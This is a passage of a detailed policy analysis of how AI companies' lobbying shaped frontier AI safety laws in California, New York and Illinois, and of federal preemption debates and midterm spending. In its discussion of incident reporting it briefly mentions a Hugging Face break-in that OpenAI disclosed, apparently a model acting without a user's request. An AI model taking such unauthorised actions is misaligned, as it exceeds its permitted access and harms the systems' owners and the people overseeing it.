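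Someone harmed by an exempt developer's model would still find it harder to prove a claim and collect damages. There may be no published framework to compare with the company's conduct, no audit and no incident report. The company is also less likely to be able to pay, whether under negligence or strict liability, and a judgment against a developer in Beijing may be impossible to collect. Congress could reduce this lack of evidence at little cost by requiring every developer that releases a model above a low threshold to keep its test results and logs for several years. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require this for frontier models.

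## How company pressure changed the state bills

California's SB 53 has a revenue test that spares most developers its heavier duties. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million in September 2025, days before the final votes. The state bills went through many such changes between first draft and signature, and a good number of them match what a company had asked for.

A match between a company's request and an amendment is weak evidence by itself that the company caused the change, because legislators also listen to lawyers, academics and governors, who may dislike the same clause for different reasons. The evidence is much stronger when the people who changed a bill explain why, as they did in California in 2024 and 2025.

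### Anthropic's requests on SB 1047

Early versions of SB 1047 created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state seek large penalties from a developer before its model had harmed anyone. The developer's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support this version. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of a long list of changes.

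Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its safety plan, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a state office that had never built a model might require the wrong things, so it wanted companies to decide what went into their plans. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only against a missing or dishonest plan, a failure to carry out the plan, or an imminent catastrophic risk.

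Anthropic wanted the law to be tougher on developers after a catastrophe. If a poor safety plan had materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. Because Anthropic was asking for clearer liability as well as less regulation, it is misleading to describe its whole list of requests as an attempt to weaken the bill.

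The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The table compares it with some of Anthropic's requests, using the company's second letter and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some functions moved to the Government Operations Agency |
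| Before any harm, allow enforcement only over safety plans and imminent risks | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Included |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is more | A threshold of $10 million |
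| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Civil penalties only |
| Drop the checks that cloud providers must make on their customers | No change |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | No change |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Still too broad, in Anthropic's view |

State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). His statement is good evidence that the letter influenced the bill, though it doesn't show what caused each change.

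It is less clear why the amended bill's legal standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic had criticized the old standard and used the new phrase, but its list did not explicitly ask legislators to make the change. Any lawyer might have suggested it, because American courts have applied reasonable care for well over a century and would have had to work out what "reasonable assurance" meant for AI.

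Open-source developers also supported the fine-tuning threshold because they feared that a cheap modification could make someone responsible for an enormous model. Legislators gave them less relief than Anthropic proposed. For a model that cost $200 million to train, Anthropic's formula would have set the threshold at $20 million, twice the bill's $10 million.

In a second letter, to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic had asked for less state control over auditing, and Amodei worried that some of the abolished Division's powers had survived in the auditing rules. The Government Operations Agency could now set binding requirements for private auditors, and developers would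 have to hire those auditors but could ignore their recommendations.

### The opposition and the veto

The amendments did not satisfy most of the bill's other opponents. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment, according to ThePrint. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta argued that the bill would make California an unfavorable place to develop and deploy AI.

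The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also objected, telling Wiener on 2 August that his bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. After the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that its requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. Congress had passed no such requirements, and still hasn't, so there was little federal law for the bill to duplicate.

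Unusually, members of Wiener's own party in Washington also opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) also quotes former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi calling the bill "more harmful than helpful". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, welcoming the amendments' flexibility but still seeing "substantial problems" in how the bill worked.

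The threat to leave California was weaker than it sounded because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill applied to companies that did business in the state, wherever they had their headquarters. To avoid the bill, a developer would have had to give up one of the largest markets in the world. Withholding particular models was more plausible, since companies had already delayed some AI products in Europe.

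The bill kept a good deal of support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it, so not all of the industry's staff shared their employers' views. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* puts the final Senate vote at 29 to 9. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than the bill received.

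Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His public reasons overlapped with the industry's. At a Salesforce conference that month, he had said he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored small but dangerous models, and three trade groups later described the same point as their position on the bill. Academics had also made this point, and the expert group Newsom appointed after the veto agreed with them.

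However, the size objection probably does not explain Newsom's whole decision, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also has a size threshold. SB 53 differs mainly in placing a lighter burden on large companies, with no shutdown requirement, audit or ban on releasing dangerous models. This suggests that Newsom cared more about how much the law demanded than about which developers it covered, although he may also have trusted a bill that drew on his own experts' report.

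### What SB 53 lost in September 2025

Wiener's second bill, when introduced in early 2025, covered whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. In July, after the expert group had recommended transparency, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. He ended one announcement of the new text with "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

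That phrase was a response to SB 1047's opponents, but it did not match Anthropic's position in 2024. In a letter that August, the company warned that if the law required only transparency, developers could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives as well as transparency, and suggested liability, insurance or private regulators.

The July version of SB 53 still had one fairly hard requirement, an independent audit of each large developer from 2030. Amendments of 5 September removed it. A report by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides raising the revenue threshold and cutting the top penalty, they made these changes:

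- The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, only to send the state confidential summaries.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who found a danger would no longer have it.

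The committee's statement establishes the general cause, but not which opponent asked for which change. Anthropic had asked legislators in 2024 to remove contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower clause, and many of the trade groups that fought SB 53 had also opposed SB 1047. Any of them might have raised that request again for SB 53.

Expert advice is unlikely to explain why legislators dropped the audit. The committee notes that the audit fitted the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, so they are an unlikely source for the higher revenue test. Legislators had set out to follow the experts' report but departed from it on both points.

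Trade groups did not get every change they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group CCIA, and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still opposed the September text unless legislators changed it further. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and no duty to justify redactions. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The law Newsom signed has no such correction period and still requires developers to justify redactions.

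The three groups also argued that the bill let small developers of dangerous models escape its requirements, and cited China's DeepSeek. This argument seemed inconsistent with one of the concessions, a higher revenue threshold that exempted more developers from the main duties. Either other opponents had asked for the higher threshold, or the groups cared less about covering small developers than about criticizing a bill that covered large ones.

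Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, after the amendments. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and pointed out that the requirements would formalize what it and several rivals already did. That is a fair reason to support a law, because it stops a competitor from quietly abandoning its safety program, but it also means the law required little that was new from Anthropic. The endorsement doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the audit removed. In 2024 the company had named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

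The change to incident reports has mattered most so far. San Francisco Public Press describes it as turning an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". The change helped keep the Hugging Face break-in outside California's reporting rules, though even the July 2025 wording might not have required a report, because the law also excludes safety tests. OpenAI now wants wider reporting rules, which would undo part of what the industry's opposition achieved.

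### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

Companies had an early chance to shape New York's bill. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, sent a draft to the leading developers months before he introduced the bill, and a second draft in December 2024. He told Transformer that some responded in detail and others chose not to (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*).

New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Its strongest clause prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The text on the New York State Senate website also required a safety plan to contain reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" that risk, so a court could have found a plan inadequate. California mainly requires a large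 developer to describe its safety practices and follow them.

Industry groups quickly asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, these included CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that called the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups. That claim seemed inconsistent with the text, which covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was milder in his criticism. He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear, and saw a risk to smaller companies.

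The campaign lasted all year. In November, the trade group NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, were still pressing Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, focused their spending in the state on bills like this one. Technology interests also held fundraisers for Hochul in the weeks before she acted, according to The American Prospect.

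New York's procedure gave Governor Hochul a strong position because she could agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it in the next session. If they refused, she could veto it, and the bill would fail unless two thirds of both chambers voted to override her. In December, Hochul crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

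Fox News reports that Hochul's draft removed the ban on risky releases, extended the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days and weakened the penalties. The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, urged the state not to "cave to the pressure" of large technology companies and investors. The two sides then negotiated, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) dates the bill that carried out their agreement to 6 January 2026. Hochul signed this second bill in March.

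| Subject | Version passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Main threshold for the heavier duties | More than $100 million spent on computing | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
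| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Private right of action | None | None |
| Dedicated office | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The best-documented success for companies is the removal of the release ban. Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025) reported that lobbyists for AI companies and the wider technology sector had asked Hochul to drop that language. The higher revenue threshold partly meets Clark's concern about smaller companies, but it is also California's threshold, so Hochul would have adopted it by copying SB 53 even if Clark had never complained.

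Hochul may have had her own reasons for copying California. Matching rules are easier for companies to follow, and President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which gave New York a reason to avoid acting alone. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that her rewrite went further than the local industry group, Tech:NYC, had sought, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Lobbying probably explains why she wanted a weaker bill, but it explains less well why she chose California's text, unless other companies asked for it in private.

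The sponsors won some concessions after her first draft. They kept the 72-hour deadline, obtained higher penalties for repeat violations than California's, and gained an office that can write rules, which was not in the bill the legislature passed. The companies had not lobbied for any of these terms. City & State (2025) still described the result as the California law with "just a handful of changes to strengthen it". In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes, who had warned against giving in, celebrated the signing as a win despite millions of dollars in lobbying.

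Because of the delay, the law was not yet in force when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If Hochul had signed the June version unchanged on the day she signed the amended one, it would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, four months before the disclosure. The June version counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued about whether the break-in met that test, but it would have had to do so within 72 hours.

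Accounts conflict about audits in New York. A Transformer article that Miller quotes says the original bill required audits, but that the requirement was removed because of industry opposition. The news service Capitol News Illinois says New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. The amended law follows California's in requiring no yearly audit.

### Why Illinois had two bills

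Illinois legislators filed two frontier AI bills in February 2026 that took opposite approaches to liability. State Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 offered developers immunity for the most serious harms if they published safety documents. SB 3261, which legislators later moved into SB 315, followed California and New York in requiring such documents without offering developers anything in return. Both sponsors were responding to the lack of federal legislation. The two rival companies then each backed a different bill.

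OpenAI backed SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified for the bill, and a spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and supported SB 3261. That position was consistent with Anthropic's 2024 letters. In them, it had wanted a bad safety plan to increase a developer's liability after a catastrophe, whereas SB 3444 would have let even a weak plan remove that liability.

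Legal experts, like Anthropic, objected to the immunity clause. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically disregards a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, whereas SB 3444 required proof of intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic's opposition can't fully explain the bill's failure, since people with no product to sell were criticizing it too.

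By May, OpenAI had changed its position, or at least how it described it. Niedermeyer wrote to the state Senate that the company did not support the safe harbor. She said it had backed SB 3444 because the bill would help align state and national standards, and had been "silent" on liability. That may be literally true of her testimony, but immunity was the bill's main legal effect, and a company that objected to it could have said so in April. OpenAI's silence does not prove that it asked Cunningham for the clause, and a sponsor may file an extreme version to leave room for bargaining.

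OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in the same testimony, and Anthropic had already endorsed the earlier version. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had told California to leave frontier AI to the federal government. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI now supported matching laws in the three states as "reverse federalism", a route to a national standard without Congress. OpenAI gains from this because complying with three nearly identical laws costs little more than complying with one.

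Neither company has explained another change to the bill. In April, SB 3261 also required a child protection plan and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The law that Governor Pritzker signed focuses on catastrophic risk. Dropping liability for harm to children would have benefited any developer with a popular chatbot, but the sponsors may equally have wanted a simpler bill that matched other states' laws.

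### When the audit survived

The yearly audit in SB 315 is the clearest example of a state bill going further than much of the industry wanted. At a hearing on 20 May, Ninia Linero of TechNet objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. She was right about standards, since the law requires auditors to check compliance but largely leaves the quality of their methods up to them. The American Innovators Network also opposed the bill, but it passed the House unanimously and only five senators voted against it.

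Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* adds that Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a political group funded by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed the bill only after it had passed. Andreessen Horowitz also backs the American Innovators Network, so two groups with a common funder took very different positions within a few weeks.

Opposition from trade groups and investors was enough to remove the audit requirement from California's bill and, according to Transformer, from New York's. Similar opposition failed in Illinois. The most obvious difference is that the two best-known developers supported the Illinois bill with the audit requirement included. If their support was decisive, large companies influenced the Illinois law too, but in favor of a stricter text.

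But 2026 differed from 2025 in other ways. Two states already required safety frameworks, so auditors now had something to check. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, also pointed to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Legislators who had heard a developer say this about its own product may have been easier to persuade.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up fairly little by supporting the bill. They already had frameworks, the audits start only in 2028, and the developer chooses the auditor. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, wants outsiders to evaluate the risks of the models themselves and help judge when they are ready for release. Such a bill could delay a product worth billions of dollars, so it would be a much better test of what the companies would accept.

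## How company pressure works on federal legislation

Illinois legislators kept the yearly audit in SB 315 despite trade groups' objections, but Congress could still override it. Federal preemption of state laws is what much of the AI industry most wants from Washington. It could let a company that has lost an argument in one state, or expects to lose it in the next, win it in every state at once. States would then have much less say over who pays for harm, who oversees developers and which developers are exempt.

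### What states would lose

A federal bill's effect on liability can depend on a few words. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under Oklahoma law for plutonium contamination, although nuclear safety is a federal responsibility. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it threw out a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter. Congress had barred states from adding "requirements" for such devices, and the Court held that duties under state injury law counted as requirements. An AI bill that overrides state "obligations" could end negligence suits unless it expressly preserves them. Rep. Lori Trahan told Hendrix that the Great American AI Act draft would preserve the common law "in full".

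Liability statutes written specifically for AI would be less secure than laws of general application. The ARCH Act, the model bill that makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, is one such statute. A court could decide that it regulates AI development and strike it down, but judges in the same state could still adopt strict liability themselves.

If Congress took over the regulation of safety frameworks and incident reports, state regulators would lose much of their work, and New York's new office would have few rules left to write.

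Developers exempt from a federal bill could also become exempt from state rules. The July FRONTIER text covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. But its preemption clause protects "artificial intelligence developers", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under that wording, a state might be unable to require incident reports from the developer of a smaller model, even though the federal bill doesn't cover that developer.

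### From a moratorium to a floor

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Center for American Progress (2025) explains that a moratorium pauses state authority without requiring a federal standard in its place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill that November. That attempt also failed.

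President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365 (11 December 2025) directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department set it up on 9 January 2026. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband program. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department still had not published its evaluation of onerous laws, and that the delay was holding up the Federal Communications Commission's work on a national disclosure standard.

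An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. Two cases about California pork show why the industry would rather have a statute:

- In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's rules on pigs too weak to walk, including a ban on selling their meat. Congress had barred states from adding to federal slaughterhouse rules.
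- In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, though nearly all of that pork came from other states. No federal statute stood in the way.

Frontier AI laws resemble the 2023 case, because Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

Federal pressure may have changed state laws even without a court ruling. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, the state's frontier AI bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 39 points, so the White House's opposition evidently did him little harm with voters.

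In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Colorado legislators had already postponed the Act once, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have required large developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits. In exchange, it would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan called preemption without a meaningful federal standard a moratorium and said she would not sign on to it. She wanted the time limit to force Congress to review the law.

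Lawyers disagree about how much that phrase covers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in the 2012 pork case. The draft's definition of development included training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A child safety law for chatbots might therefore be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models, even if its text applied only to chatbot operators.

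Trahan's office gave a shorter list of affected laws than Bullock did. According to Saxena, the office named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, California's law on training-data summaries, and parts of its watermarking law. Bullock would add Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, among other laws. He worries even more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

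Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that the industry would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

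The July FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It left in place state rules on protecting minors, on businesses that deploy AI and on state purchasing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the change, according to Capitol Releases.

The clause barred only "new" obligations, a word that could cause disputes. For example, Illinois enacted its audit requirement in 2026, but the audits start in 2028, so a court might have to decide whether the requirement counts as new.

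Trahan's outline of 19 November replaces this clause with "floor preemption", which overrides weaker state laws but keeps more protective ones. Somebody will have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose federal law gives every frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident, while a state requires reports within 24 hours but only from companies with $1 billion in revenue. The state law would be stricter for the companies it covers but would not apply to other developers.

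At the panel Keith covered, Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that ordinary conflict rules could settle direct disagreements between state and federal law. Those rules generally override a state law if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the federal one. In this example, a large company can obey both by reporting within 24 hours.

| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Developers' new federal duties |
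|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year pause | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and loss of some federal money | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Frameworks, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Similar duties, in three tiers |
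| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Similar duties, plus disclosures and audits about self-improvement |

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state. It could write a separate report for California but could hardly train a separate model, so the strictest state's rules on training would in effect apply everywhere. People in Ohio, for example, would live under rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. President Trump made a similar point in July 2025, when he called for a single federal standard that "supersedes all states". *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* argues that American digital technology succeeded because Congress chose in the 1990s not to let every state license it.

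Federal officials could also enforce some rules better than states can. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to write standards for AI.

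Republican votes may also depend on preemption. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking, but he has not joined her revised bill. If Trump vetoes every bill that sets only a floor, a compromise that includes preemption may be the only way to get a federal law before his term ends in January 2029.

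The cost argument is weaker. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. But when CCIA published its analysis that November, California's SB 53 was the only frontier safety law in force or due to take effect. The other enacted laws covered different subjects, and a federal frontier bill would not affect most of them.

### The case for a floor

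Three states enacted frontier laws within ten months, while Congress has enacted none. If federal law barred states from setting stricter rules, Congress's first rules would stay in place until Congress changed them, however much the models changed. Trahan cites the example of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post. She says Congress never had to review whether it worked. Her June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but Fiefia told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

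States can also try different approaches at the same time. Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent bodies will come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss. For example, California had removed an audit from SB 53, so a ceiling based on California's law would have prevented Illinois from trying its audit.

The Center for American Progress recommends the Clean Air Act as a model, because its federal standards set a baseline and states can adopt stronger protections. States can set tighter limits for factories, but only California can write its own standards for new cars. It needs federal permission to do so, and other states may copy its standards. Cars are treated differently because carmakers sell the same product nationwide, which is much the same argument the AI industry makes. Carmakers have coped with two sets of rules for decades,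 but fifty would be much harder.

For frontier safety, the case is currently stronger for a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter laws, than for overriding those laws. The three state laws are nearly identical, so replacing them with one rule would save developers little. The need for federal expertise is a reason to pass a strong federal law, but Congress can do that without canceling state laws. The case for overriding them would be stronger if several states required their own approval before a release, because a developer would then have to wait for the slowest state. Bullock suggests a reasonable compromise in which Congress overrides state rules on transparency, incident reports and audits only where it sets up strong federal versions.

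### What OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that one of OpenAI's top executives endorsed the FRONTIER Act's mandatory third-party safety reviews, though the company did not endorse the whole bill. The reviews would add fairly little to OpenAI's obligations, because Illinois law will require audits anyway and the company has already promised them under the White House accord. A federal requirement would put the same burden on rivals that have made no such promise.

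Anthropic's public position has been bolder than its lobbying. In June 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. He wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

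In the autumn, Anthropic's lobbyists circulated the AEGIS draft. It would let a judge halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also override some state AI laws. *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft "represents the proposals" in the June framework.

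State laws use almost the same numbers for a different purpose. In California, developers have to plan for a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries long before anyone expects the harm. AEGIS uses the same number to determine when the government can act. If a model were certain to cause $900 million in damage but no deaths or injuries, the draft would give officials no power to halt it. Anthropic could reply that halting a product is much more drastic than requiring a plan. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before a halt, but it does not explain why officials should have to tolerate a $900 million loss that is certain to happen.

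### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei went much further in a second essay about slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes them:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release.
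2. Government agencies or licensed firms would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors do.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a model could pass one only if safety had improved to match.

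Amodei suggests no values for these thresholds. He would apply the law only to frontier companies, so smaller developers would be exempt.

Dario Amodei now wants federal law to set a floor that leaves states "free to go further in most areas", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei had also opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, so AEGIS was the exception to his usual position on preemption.

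His position on liability is less generous to victims than it first looks. He says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which rules out immunity like that in Illinois SB 3444. But he would hold companies liable only when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which rules out strict liability. He would also divide responsibility according to fault, so a victim could recover only part of their losses if the other wrongdoers could not pay.

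Critics of the essay want tighter limits. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast", Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so regulators might end up endorsing dangerous companies. Their argument applies to any system that approves models one at a time, including the MONITOR Act.

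Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want shared standards, which would reduce the risk that a company loses customers to a rival by stopping at a limit.

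Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they might need an exemption or a statute that imposes the limits on everyone. Senator Josh Hawley had already rejected an exemption at a hearing on 30 September, where he objected to letting AI companies collaborate and help write the rules for their own industry. MeriTalk quotes his answer to such proposals as "no, no, no". He wants to make the companies liable for the damage their agents do.

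Hawley is right to be suspicious of companies that write their own rules. AEGIS shows how a company's draft can protect the company in clauses that few voters will read. Legislators still need information that only developers have, such as how their agents behave in internal tests, but they can get it through public hearings or subpoenas without letting the companies draft the law. Hawley's remedy depends on companies being able to pay, which none could do after the worst catastrophes.

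President Trump objects to regulation itself. On 14 September, after several AI executives had called for slower development, he asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. Two weeks later he and the companies signed the White House safety accord, which he described as "morally binding". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the new Democratic Congress could face a chilly response from the White House if it passes a bill.

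### Money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports candidates who favor a national AI framework, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. The network's main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman backed out of donating a further $25 million in September 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reports by WIRED, TechCrunch and the New York Times.

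In November 2025 the network chose Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. An attack like this can discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI bills, whatever the result of the race. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused the network of trying to intimidate lawmakers.

Public First, its main rival, supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million. The group opposes preemption unless Congress sets strong federal standards. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, is also critical of the AI industry.

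| Candidate | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Darline Graham, South Carolina Republican | Over $2 million in support from Leading the Future's Republican arm | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina Republican | Over $500,000 in support from the same arm | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Montana Republican | Over $500,000 in support from the same arm, and over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
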